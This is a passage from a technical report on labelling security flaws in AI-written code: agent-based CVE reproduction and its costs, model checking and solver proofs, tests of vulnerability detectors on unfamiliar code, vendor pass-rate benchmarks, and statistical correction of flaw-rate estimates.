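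A published proof of concept shortens the work, but most flaws don't have one. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 reports from 13 databases and compared them with the 234,982 CVEs recorded by July 2024. They found no proof of concept for 78.9% of the CVEs. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the comparison relied on CVE numbers, which fewer than one in five reports included.

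Dang and colleagues then asked researchers and students with security experience to reproduce 150 CVEs that did have published reports. Only 42 attacks worked from the reports alone. The participants got another 76 working by combining reports, debugging the code and asking language models to fill in missing details. Scripted attacks took 3 hours on average and attacks with manual steps took 5.5 hours, not counting software setup. Setup was also the main obstacle in the 32 cases that never worked. The reports were little help with step 3, since only 0.8% of those in the wider collection explained how to tell that the attack had succeeded.

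Wang and colleagues found the same shortage. They started with 448 CVEs in Python projects and followed 2,493 links from the National Vulnerability Database. A language model flagged pages for 109 of the CVEs (24%) as containing a complete attack script, and the researchers found only one false positive when they tested the scripts. The 24% is close to the 21% for which Dang and colleagues found a proof of concept. The finished benchmark contains only the 23 CVEs that Wang and colleagues selected for automated testing, so it understates how many attacks exist.

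Agents have made it much cheaper to reproduce known flaws. CVE-Genie attempted 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025 and reproduced 428, more than half of which had no public proof of concept. NICE, by Nguyen and colleagues, writes each reproduction as a recipe that rebuilds the same virtual machines years later. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAILOR, which creates the accounts and stored data that an attack on a web application often needs before attempting it. *SEC-bench* (2025) reports its price per verified flaw.

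| System | CVEs attempted | Reproduced | Average price | Price per working attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | 841 | 428 (51%) | $2.77 | $5.44 |
| NICE | 110 | 60 (55%) | $0.73 | $1.34 |
| TAILOR | 200 | 112 (56%) | $2.79 | $4.98 |
| SEC-bench | – | 200 | $0.87 | $0.87 |

The figures in the last column for the first three systems are based on the assumption that the average price covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. The prices also can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks differed. For example, NICE reuses public attacks, while He and colleagues deliberately chose CVEs that were complicated to set up.

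None of these prices includes human review, and the agents' own reports of success aren't fully reliable. When He and colleagues had 51 of TAILOR's claimed effects replayed independently, only 36 occurred again. If that rate held for all of TAILOR's results, each label confirmed by replay would cost about 1.4 times the price in the table, or roughly $7, still far less than 10 hours of an analyst's time.

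The cheap labels are also unevenly spread across kinds of software. CVE-Genie reproduced 73% of the flaws in code libraries, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs. It reproduced 16 of 37 path traversal flaws. The rates for different kinds of software vary partly because its agents can type commands but cannot click through an interface, so a training set built from its successes would contain too many flaws that are easy to trigger from a command line. Other benchmarks cover harder targets. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) has 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, each with a check for candidate attacks.

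### Attacking AI-written programs

All of these systems start from a description of a known flaw, which newly written code doesn't have. Ullah and colleagues measured how much the description matters, using 15 CVEs that CVE-Genie could reproduce consistently with full information. It reproduced 10 without the patch and 9 with only the CVE's short description. These were easy cases by design, and even the short description revealed that a flaw existed and roughly what it was.

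Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) specify in advance what each program in their benchmark, *BaxBench*, should do. For each of the 392 tasks, a model writes a back end, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The researchers first run functional tests to check that the program works. They then attack the running program end to end and label it insecure if an attack succeeds.

This works because the task can specify the form of the requests a back end receives. If every program for a task must accept the same file request, a labeller can send the same path traversal attack to all of them, however each model wrote its code. Designing the attack takes the most work, but the labeller does it only once per task. Labelling another program then takes little more than running it.

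On average, Vero and colleagues could exploit more than half of the functionally correct programs that each model wrote. All of these programs had passed the functional tests, so those tests missed many security flaws. The rate is a lower bound on the share of vulnerable programs, because attacks can also miss flaws. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

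Most AI-written code isn't a solution to a benchmark task, so somebody has to search it for unknown flaws. The cost per flaw found then depends mostly on how rare flaws are. In the earlier example, 100 of 3,400 functions are vulnerable. If an agent attacks every function at $2.77 each and succeeds on 51% of the vulnerable ones, it finds 51 flaws for $9,418, or about $185 per flaw. This estimate is optimistic, because the 51% comes from flaws that somebody had already described.

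The search also provides weak evidence that the other 3,349 functions are secure. They still contain 49 vulnerable ones, so the chance that any one of them is vulnerable has fallen only from 2.9% to 1.5%. Labeling them all "secure" would be right 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.1% without running any attacks.

### What a report costs the person who checks it

By early 2026, AI systems were finding unknown flaws in mature software. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* says Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious issues in open-source projects, which people then helped to validate and patch. SRLabs argues that the scarce resource is now expert time to check such findings. SRLabs sells code audits, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its examples support the argument.

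In February 2026, Joe Malcolm wrote to a security mailing list about the three of those 500 issues that Anthropic had described in detail. None of the three appeared to have a CVE, and two did not appear in any release at the time. Malcolm asked whether the maintainers might disagree about how much the issues mattered. An issue can be a real defect, confirmed by its finders, and still not be a vulnerability under the maintainers' threat model.

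In the same discussion, Eli Schwartz pointed to a proposed change in OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The change replaced calls to `strcat`, a C function that joins strings, and one stated reason was that `strcat` attracts scanner warnings and CVE reports. Schwartz took this as an attempt to reduce the number of reports, not as a sign that the developers thought the old code was dangerous. Changes like this can add errors to the labels that researchers mine from commits, because a script that searches for security fixes would probably find the word "CVE" in the discussion and mark the old code as vulnerable.

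curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows what happens when weak reports pile up. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to reduce the number of low-quality reports and the work of checking them. The project also tried receiving reports through GitHub, but in February it announced a return to HackerOne, a platform built for handling vulnerability reports. It needed to discuss reports privately, track the quality of each reporter's submissions, ban people who abused the process and publish invalid reports clearly marked as invalid. The rewards did not come back.

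False reports make confirmed flaws more expensive, just as wrong labels make correct ones more expensive. If checking a report takes one hour and one report in ten describes a real flaw, each confirmed flaw takes ten hours, about as long as Mu and colleagues' analysts may have spent reproducing one by hand. A cheaper bug finder can therefore make confirmed labels more expensive if it produces more false reports.

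The obvious remedy is to make each report quicker to check. SRLabs recommends accepting a finding only if it comes with a small reproducer, a failing test or an argument that untrusted input can reach the dangerous code. NICE makes reproducers easier to check by separating the attack from the evidence of its effect. For example, a reproducer might end by testing whether an ordinary user now has full control of the machine. A reviewer can judge that result without understanding how the attack works, but still has to decide whether the starting conditions were realistic. SRLabs found in its own audits that validating AI-generated findings and judging this kind of context still took the most effort.

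### Bounded model checking

Running more attacks cannot prove that no other attack would work. A model checker can check many inputs at once by turning the program into a logical formula and using a solver to determine whether any input leads to a forbidden state.

Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, explain the method. A state *s* records the value of every variable and the program's current position. Let *I*(*s*₀) mean that *s*₀ is a valid starting state, *T*(*s*, *s*′) that the program can go from *s* to *s*′ in one step, and *φ*(*s*) that nothing is wrong in *s*, for example that no array access falls outside its array. Bounded model checking up to *k* steps asks whether the following formula can be true:

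*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*φ*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*φ*(*s*ₖ))

The formula is true when the program starts in a valid state, runs for *k* steps and breaks the rule at some point. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe a failing run. If it proves that no such values exist, no run breaks the rule within *k* steps.

The bound matters because many flaws appear late. Suppose a loop copies a user's text into a buffer with room for ten characters and stops only when the text ends. A checker has to follow the loop for at least eleven rounds to find an input that writes past the end. A checker can use induction to prove that a loop is safe however long it runs. It shows that the rule holds at the start, and that whenever the rule has held for *k* steps in a row, it must hold for the next one.

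Tihanyi and colleagues used this method to label FormAI-v2, a set of 331,000 C programs written by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Pro 1.0. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics with one of 100 styles, so it might ask for a QR code reader in a "relaxed" style. After they removed near-duplicates, 310,531 programs remained, averaging 86 lines. They ran the model checker ESBMC on each program for up to 500 seconds.

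| Result | Share of programs | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| Violation found | 62.07% | Some input breaks one of ESBMC's rules |
| Verified | 8.27% | No input breaks any of the rules |
| Out of time | 26.99% | Unknown |
| Error | 2.67% | Unknown |

The machine time for these labels is cheap. Even if every program had used its full 500 seconds, the total would have come to about 1.7 hours of one processor's time per "verified" label. No human reviewer could label 310,531 programs for what that processor time costs.

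Programs that time out are probably mostly vulnerable. When Tihanyi and colleagues raised the time limit from 1 second to 300 in a trial on 1,000 programs, the number of undecided programs fell from 177 to 25 and the number with violations rose from 336 to 491, while the number verified barely changed, from 474 to 471. Leaving the timeouts out of a dataset would therefore remove many of the flaws that take longer to find.

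The 62% is nevertheless a poor estimate of how often the models wrote exploitable code. ESBMC checks general rules of C programming and assumes no particular attacker. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4 wrote a program that adds two numbers typed by the user. ESBMC reported three vulnerabilities, one for a sum too large to store and one for each of the two calls to `scanf`, which reads the numbers. The oversized sum is a real defect, but only the user can trigger it, and the user gains nothing by doing so. The `scanf` reports are less justified, because reading a single integer into an integer variable writes a fixed number of bytes and can't overrun the variable. Warnings about `scanf` make up 28% of the violations in the dataset, although some concern text input, where an overrun is possible.

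The "verified" label, by contrast, can miss serious flaws. ESBMC has no rules for SQL injection, command injection or weak encryption, and Tihanyi and colleagues say that a verified program may contain any of these. A C version of the download function with the missing slash could pass, since reading the wrong file breaks no rule about memory or arithmetic.

### Proofs that code is vulnerable

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) use a solver to prove that code contains flaws. They gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected 3,500 pieces of code. The prompts covered memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT, the tool that produced the labels.

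COBALT first looks for suspicious patterns, as a scanner does. For some patterns, it then uses the solver Z3 to search for an input that causes the fault. A typical case is the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, *n* = 2³⁰ + 1 gives 2³² + 4 bytes, which wraps around to 4. The program has room for one integer but needs room for about a billion.

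COBALT flagged 55.8% of the code, or about 1,950 pieces, but Z3 proved only 1,055 findings. Some of these may come from the same piece, so at most 30% of the code had a proven flaw. The other flagged pieces were labelled from patterns alone. The "clean" label is weaker still, because it means only that COBALT recognised no suspicious pattern, and nobody proved anything about that code.

Z3 proves that the multiplication can wrap around for some *n*, but not that an attacker can choose *n*, which often depends on code outside the sample. Most servers also calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, where 2³⁰ + 1 causes no wraparound. Blain and Noiseux wrote test programs for seven findings of various kinds, and six produced the expected fault. In the seventh, a path traversal flaw, the installed version of Python blocked the attack. Because they picked these seven by hand, the result doesn't give an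 error rate for the other findings.

They compared COBALT with six other tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, on an earlier set of 250 pieces of code from 50 prompts and five models. Together, the six tools missed 88 of the 90 findings that Z3 had proved. This is good evidence that they overlook overflow in memory allocation, but it isn't a fair measure of the tools overall, because the 90 findings came from COBALT and the comparison leaves out any flaws it missed. On the same prompts, telling the models to write secure code reduced the share of code that COBALT flagged from 64.8% to only 60.8%.

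Blain and Noiseux also tested whether models could recognise flaws in their own code. They gave 89 of the 90 proven examples back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The results ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large.

Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it when writing code. The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because they report no reviews of secure code, and a model that calls everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The 78.7% measures only recall. Running the same review on corrected versions of the 89 programs would have let them measure precision too.

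### What a specification leaves out

ESBMC could check 310,531 programs without anyone describing what each was for, because its rules apply to every C program. No general rule determines which files a customer may download. To prove the download function secure, somebody first has to specify precisely what it must never do, and the result depends on what they choose. They then have to prove that the code satisfies this specification for every request.

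| Whenever `download` returns a file, … | Without the slash | With the slash |
|---|---|---|
| its resolved path begins with `/srv/files` | Proved | Proved |
| its resolved path begins with `/srv/files/` | Refuted by `../files-private/payroll.csv` | Proved |
| the file is stored inside `/srv/files`, even after following links | Refuted by the same request | Refuted if an attacker can create links |

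The first statement contains the same mistake as the program, so the vulnerable function satisfies it, and the proof is valid even though the payroll file still leaks. The solver produces the attack when given either the second or the third statement, but only the third accounts for symbolic links. Each proof also depends on the solver having an accurate model of Python's path functions.

A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. A function that refuses every request meets all three statements, since it never returns a file. The specification needs a second part that defines which requests must succeed, such as any request for an ordinary file inside the folder.

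If a model writes both the code and the specification, it can make the same mistake in both. For example, it may write the folder check as "the path begins with `/srv/files`" in the code, then use the same condition as the property to prove. SRLabs advises that people should be responsible for the threat model and the rules that a system must never break, and that changes to areas such as permissions and payments should state those rules explicitly. For the download function, the reviewer would read one sentence instead of a program, but would still have to think of the sibling folder.

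## Testing whether a detector works on AI-written code

Most security labels describe human-written code in projects well known enough to have vulnerability records. A team that trains a detector on those labels today will mostly use it on code that a model has just written. That code may be out-of-distribution, meaning it differs systematically from the detector's training and test code. If so, a good test score is weak evidence that the detector works on AI-written code.

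New code can differ from labelled code in its project, date, language, weakness type or author. A detector may work on a new project but fail on a new language, so each difference needs its own test. The usual method is to split the labelled data so that the detector is tested on a kind of code left out of its training. Any such split can leak, meaning that the training data still contains information that reveals the test answers.

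| What is new | Split that tests it | Leak that spoils the test |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Train on some repositories, test on others | Projects copy files and libraries from one another |
| Date | Train on flaws disclosed before a cut-off, test on later ones | The detector's underlying model has already read the later code |
| Language | Train on C, test on Python | The same library exists in both languages |
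| Weakness type | Leave out one CWE, then test on it | The same mistake also appears under a neighbouring CWE |
| Author | Train on human-written code, test on one model's code | The "human" set contains AI-written code, or answers to one prompt land on both sides |

Two of these leaks could easily happen with PyMdown's path flaw. INCIBE lists it under CWE-22, while GitHub's rule for the same mistake belongs to CWE-23, so a team that withholds every CWE-22 example may still train on examples of the same missing separator. The flaw entered the code in 2023 and became public in 2026. A test on vulnerabilities from 2026 would therefore include it, although the detector's underlying model could have been trained on the code years earlier. Developers of large models seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't rule this out.

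Near-duplicates can spoil any of the five splits. Nong and colleagues cite research in which up to 68% of train and test pairs were near-duplicates, and they found that 49 of the 90 datasets open to this leak do not address it. Removing exact copies helps only a little, because a copy with one renamed variable no longer matches.

Randomly splitting the data can distort test results by separating the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. Suppose the training set contains the repaired `download` function, labelled secure, and the test set contains the version without the slash. A detector that memorises its training data will label the test version secure because the two look almost identical. That error doesn't show how the detector would judge an unfamiliar path check, so both versions have to be in the same set.

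### Unseen projects and later flaws

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, built splits that avoid most of these leaks. They merged PrimeVul with two other datasets, kept only memory and resource flaws in C and C++, and discarded any pair in which either half duplicated another snippet, which left 8,065 pairs. They withheld whole projects first, then flaws disclosed in 2024, then certain kinds of fix, identified by grouping the changed lines by their text. The test set has 845 pairs.

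They trained CodeBERT, a small code model, and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

| Test pairs | Both halves correct |
|---|---|
| Familiar code | 39.5% |
| Unfamiliar kind of fix | 22.5% |
| Flaws disclosed in 2024 | 19.8% |
| Unseen projects | 18.9% |

Tossing a coin for each half would get 25% of pairs right. Ievtushenko and colleagues' other numbers suggest that the detector mostly misses the fix, although they take its scores below 25% as a sign that it systematically misjudges the fix. If it gets both halves right in a share *c* of pairs and gives both halves the same verdict in a share *s*, its accuracy on single functions is *c* + *s*/2, because the same verdict for both halves is always right about exactly one. On unseen projects the accuracy was 51.7%, so *s* is about 66%. In the remaining 15% or so of pairs, it had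 the halves the wrong way round. When it gave the halves different verdicts, it was right 28 times and wrong 23 times, which is hardly better than guessing.

The figures for the 2024 flaws look similar in the table, but the results differ under the same calculation. Accuracy was 57.4%, so the detector gave both halves the same verdict in 75% of pairs and reversed them in only 5%. When it distinguished the halves, it was right about four times in five. This detector had much more trouble with an unfamiliar project than with flaws from a later date.

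Detecting flaws would probably be harder still in real use. When a pair was longer than 1,500 characters, the researchers cut it down to the changed lines and up to eight lines of code around them. This kept the flaw within the model's input limit, but it also narrowed the search to the code near the flaw, which nobody can do for a flaw that hasn't been found.

A detector's confidence gives little warning that code is unlike its training data. The researchers measured how far each test function lay from its nearest training example, using the numbers that CodeBERT computes to represent the code. Qwen2.5-Coder, a larger model, was 68% accurate on the nearest tenth of functions and 54% accurate on the farthest tenth, but its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. A team can calculate this distance for AI-written code without buying any labels. It's a rough guide at best, since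 the 2024 flaws lay farthest from the training data but lowered performance less than the unseen projects did.

None of these splits separates human-written code from AI-written code. Guessing how a detector's performance would change between them requires knowing how the two differ, and most of the evidence on that comes from code that models wrote in response to researchers' prompts.

### Flaw rates on researchers' prompts

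Veracode, which sells code-security tools, publishes the longest-running series, and the pass marks come from its own test. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weakness types. In each, a model completes a function from a comment, with no mention of security. The October 2026 round covered 18 models. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) gives the pass rates by weakness type for July and October, and ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* gives those for 2025.

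| Weakness | 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | 12.6% |

In log injection, a user's input reaches a log file unfiltered, so an attacker can forge entries. Vonk suggests that models haven't improved at avoiding log injection because they have to follow the input through the whole application, whereas they can often avoid cross-site scripting by choosing a safer standard function. Tracing the input is also a problem for detectors, since most published ones judge a single function in isolation.

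The headline figures look better than the table. Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at a record 73%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave a summer average of 56%, with GPT-5.5 first at 68%, the previous record. But the summer round tested only 11 models, so part of the rise may come from testing more models. Vonk also noticed that the four October rates by weakness type average only 50.4%. If the test still has equal numbers of tasks for each type, that average should be 62% too, and Veracode hasn't explained the gap. Averaged the same way, the rates have improved by about one point since July.

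The 73% score is also a record by only one point. Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, again on 80 tasks. With so few tasks, the margin of error around a score of 73% is about ten points either way.

The choice of language matters about as much as the choice of model. In October, pass rates ranged from 44% to 73% across models. Java code passed 31% of the time, compared with 57% to 64% for the other three languages. The gap was similar in the summer round, with Python at 63% and Java at 30%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. If a detector were tested only on Python, the base rate of flaws would therefore be very different when it was used on a Java project.

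Results differ in other tests, even for strong models. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, found vulnerabilities in code from all seven models they tested, and most of these vulnerabilities were critical or high in severity. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave 26 Python prompts to four Claude models and ran two scanners on the first drafts. On the earliest prompts used to test GitHub Copilot, 40% of Copilot's code was vulnerable. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, reused 17 of the Python prompts from that set and sampled 25 answers to each from models with downloadable weights.

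| Model | Test | Code with no flaw reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol | Veracode, October 2026 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | Veracode, summer 2026 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Surikov | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Surikov | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Surikov | 34.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Surikov | 30.6% |
| CodeGemma 7B, instruction-tuned | Vallez and colleagues | 89.6% |
| CodeLlama 70B, instruction-tuned | Vallez and colleagues | 62.6% |

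The tests in the table counted different things, so their results can't be used to rank the models. Vallez and colleagues looked only for the weakness each prompt was meant to provoke, whereas Surikov counted anything either scanner reported. Ranking the models by these results would put CodeGemma, a small and old model, far ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

Even within one test, the wording of the prompts can change which model ranks as safer. Vallez and colleagues rewrote their 17 prompts as plain English instructions, with ten rewordings of each. The share of vulnerable code rose from 18.2% to 27% for Qwen3-Coder and fell from 26.4% to 24% for the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama, so Qwen3-Coder went from the safer of the two to the riskier. Researchers also choose these prompts because an ordinary answer could easily contain a flaw, so a failure rate of 27% on them doesn't mean that 27% of a model's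 everyday code is vulnerable.

### AI-written code in real projects

In *LLMVul*, Farhad and Dass (2026) searched 321,000 commits in popular C and C++ projects for signs of AI help, such as a tag naming Claude Code as co-author. They extracted 21,430 distinct functions and labelled 7.2% of them vulnerable. Surikov cites a study of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, which found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. A file usually holds several functions, so the two studies' rates per function may be closer than these percentages.

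Both rates are far below the failure rates on researchers' prompts, partly because of what people ask models to write. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined commits from the 1,000 leading GitHub repositories between 2022 and 2025. AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation, boilerplate and the code that connects components, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. This has probably changed where models now write most of the code. Human review also removes some flaws before a merge, so the base rate will be higher for a detector that checks code before review than in studies of merged code.

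*AI Code in the Wild* also found that some weakness types were over-represented in AI-written code, and that nearly identical insecure templates turned up in unrelated projects. The second finding undermines splitting training and test data by project. When people write the code, holding out a repository usually keeps its developers' habits out of the training data too. But if one model wrote the same flawed function for 50 repositories, the detector can train on 49 copies and be tested on the last one. Duplicates therefore have to be removed across all projects before the split. In LLMVul, 26% of the extracted functions were exact duplicates of others, and one project supplied 29% of the functions that remained after duplicates were removed.

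The LLMVul labels need further checking before they can be used to test a detector. Farhad and Dass called a function vulnerable if at least two of three tools flagged it. Flawfinder looks for calls to functions on a list of risky ones, and another of the tools is a set of 54 text patterns based partly on a similar list, so the two tools' results are hardly independent. Of the 1,540 vulnerable labels, 411 are only for using a dangerous function. The researchers read 100 of the flagged functions and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.79), but they don't report how many of the 100 labels they upheld, so when a detector's result differs from a label, the label may be wrong.

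Authorship is also uncertain. Farhad and Dass found signs of AI help in only 2.2% of commits, but code without such signs may still come from a model. Software that guesses authorship from the code may not be reliable either. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that detectors of machine-written prose often fail on the output of a model they weren't trained on, and the same could happen with code. The safest human-written sample is code from before mid-2022, when GitHub Copilot went on general sale. But comparing it with newer AI-written code changes both the author and the date, so a flaw detector's lower score on the AI-written code could be due to either.

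### The missing transfer experiment

A direct test would be to train a detector on human-written flaws, then compare its results on human-written and AI-written code with the same language, weakness type and kind of project. Published experiments like this are hard to find, and Farhad and Dass still listed the question as open in September 2026. They also write that recent work has demonstrated poor transfer, but they cite PrimeVul, which contains only human-written functions. OpenAI has reported related evidence from a different kind of detector, a model that reviews code changes, which had lower recall on model-written code.

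A detector could do better or worse on AI-written code than on human-written code. Models learn from human code and may repeat its mistakes in a tidier, more conventional style, which would make the flaws easier to detect. But the flaws that survive in fluent code may be the ones that look like proper checks, as in the download function. The poor results on unseen projects show that detectors can fail even on unfamiliar human-written code. Until someone runs the experiment, recall on human-written code shouldn't count as an estimate of recall on AI-written code.

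Much of the material for testing a detector on AI-written code comes from repository-level benchmarks, in which a model writes code inside a complete project. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws 40 flaws in real web projects from more than 100,000 vulnerability records. For each flaw, it removes the surrounding code and has a model write a replacement, with related files from the project as context. A static rule written for that CVE then checks whether the flaw has come back. Researchers could run a detector on both the original human code and the model's replacement, keeping the project, language and intended weakness the same.

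A.S.E is too small and too selective to show on its own whether a detector works on AI-written code. It has 120 tasks, but 80 are altered versions of the original 40, with renamed variables or rearranged control flow. The altered versions help show whether a model has memorised the originals, but they add little independent evidence about a detector, and each has to stay on the same side of a data split as its source. Lian and colleagues also kept only flaws where existing scanners had flagged the lines changed by the fix. This made the labels more reliable but excluded the flaws that scanners miss. Replacement code with a new kind of flaw would also pass the scanner rule. The best of the 26 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 52.79 out of 100, but that was in 2025, so the score is weak evidence about current models.

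### Why labels age

A function's label stays valid when a new model comes out, because the function hasn't changed. But the old functions may no longer represent the code under review.

Precision can fall when a new model writes fewer flaws, even if the detector works as well as before. The earlier detector, which finds 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of secure code, has a precision of 41% at LLMVul's flaw rate of 7.2%. If the new model halves that rate, precision drops to 25%, and developers reading the reports will think the detector has got worse. Recall can also change if the new model makes different mistakes.

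A newer model doesn't always write code with fewer flaws. In Surikov's test, Claude Sonnet 5's first drafts were clean 34.8% of the time, compared with 46.9% for Sonnet 4.6. Averages over many models change more slowly. In Veracode's results, cross-site scripting and log injection made up 84% of all failures in 2025 and 85% in October 2026. A new release is therefore a reason to check whether the old labels still fit, though most of them may.

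A labelled program describes only one model's output, but a team can reuse a task that comes with a ready-made attack, as in the benchmark by Vero and colleagues, to test the next model's programs. These tasks become less useful once they are public, because later models may train on them. Old labels remain useful for training and for checking that a new detector hasn't become worse, but a team needs fresh ones to estimate how well the detector performs now.

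### A minimal test plan

The smallest useful test compares a detector's recall on human-written and AI-written flaws and then checks its reports on ordinary code.

1. Fix the detector and its reporting threshold before looking at any test results.
2. Collect 100 human-written vulnerable-fixed pairs from projects that the detector hasn't seen, disclosed after its training data ends.
3. Collect 100 AI-written pairs from the model now in use, matched by language and weakness type. Give the model tasks with ready-made attacks, keep one program per task that an attack breaks, and have an expert make the smallest repair that removes the flaw. If attacks break a quarter of the programs, this takes about 400 tasks.
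4. Draw 300 AI-written functions at random from the changes that the detector will review, and have an expert read every function it flags.

The size of 100 comes from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

vulnerable examples. A fall from 80% to 60% takes 78 in each set, and a fall from 80% to 70% takes 290. With 100 in each, the test will usually reveal a large loss of recall and may well miss a moderate one. If recall comes out at 80% on both sets, the true difference could still be about 11 points in either direction.

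The formula assumes independent examples, so each task should supply only one program. If every task supplies *m* programs and results within a task have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective sample size is divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, 100 programs from 20 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, provide only as much information as about 33 independent programs.

An expert has to review only the functions in the random sample that the detector flags. At a base rate of 7.2%, about 22 of the 300 functions are vulnerable. The earlier detector would flag 19 of them, along with 28 secure ones, and reviewing all 47 at half an hour each would take about 24 hours. These reviews give an estimate of the detector's precision on the team's own code, but not of its recall, because nobody reads the 253 functions it passed.

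## Estimating flaw rates from a few expert labels

To count the flaws that a detector misses, experts have to read some of the code it passed. They can't read everything, since 10,000 code changes at half an hour each would take one person about two and a half years. A few hundred labels can still give a usable estimate of how often a system writes vulnerable code, though the error in that estimate depends heavily on which changes the experts read.

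In an invented example, a model has written 10,000 code changes, of which 200 (2%) are vulnerable. An automated reviewer checks them all, flagging 80% of the vulnerable changes and 5% of the secure ones.

| | Vulnerable | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The reviewer's precision is 25%, and it misses 40 flaws. The team sees only the last column, so it knows only that the reviewer flagged 6.5% of the changes. This is more than three times the true flaw rate.

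### Correcting the flagged rate

A team that knows the reviewer's error rates can work backwards. With recall *r*, base rate *b* and false-alarm rate *f*, the reviewer flags a share *p* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*) of all changes. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

which here is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct answer. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' output.

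The formula works only if the reviewer's error rates hold for the code under review, but a team may have measured them on human-written code. With the flagged share fixed at 6.5%, the next table shows what the true flaw rate would be if the reviewer's error rates on AI-written code were different.

| Recall | False alarms | Rate of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
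| 80% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 7% | Below zero |

A one-point change in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimated flaw rate more than a 20-point change in recall, because three quarters of the flags are false alarms. A negative estimate means that one of the team's numbers is wrong. If the team knows only that recall is between 60% and 90% and the false-alarm rate is between 4% and 6%, the flaw rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 4.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) narrows ranges like this by combining these limits with a small set of expert labels.

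Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on one kind of comparison also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments, using error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs. None of the 164 compared two human reviewers, so the paper assumes the same rates hold for those comparisons, which it describes as plausible but untested.

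Using one set of error rates to compare two models is riskier still. Suppose a newer model writes vulnerable code only 1.5% of the time, but its style leads the reviewer to wrongly flag 6% of its secure changes. The reviewer flags 7.1% of its changes overall, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 2.8%, so the safer model looks worse. Fiedler (2026) found a similar reversal in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader, Mistral Large, was 38 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one from Qwen 2.5, but only 9 points more likely with answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler recommends measuring this gap separately for each model before using the same correction for both.

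No correction helps when a weak reviewer flags nothing, because its reported rate of zero gives almost no information about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that caught roughly a fifth of known defect patterns and, in one test, reported no defects at all.

### Spending 400 labels

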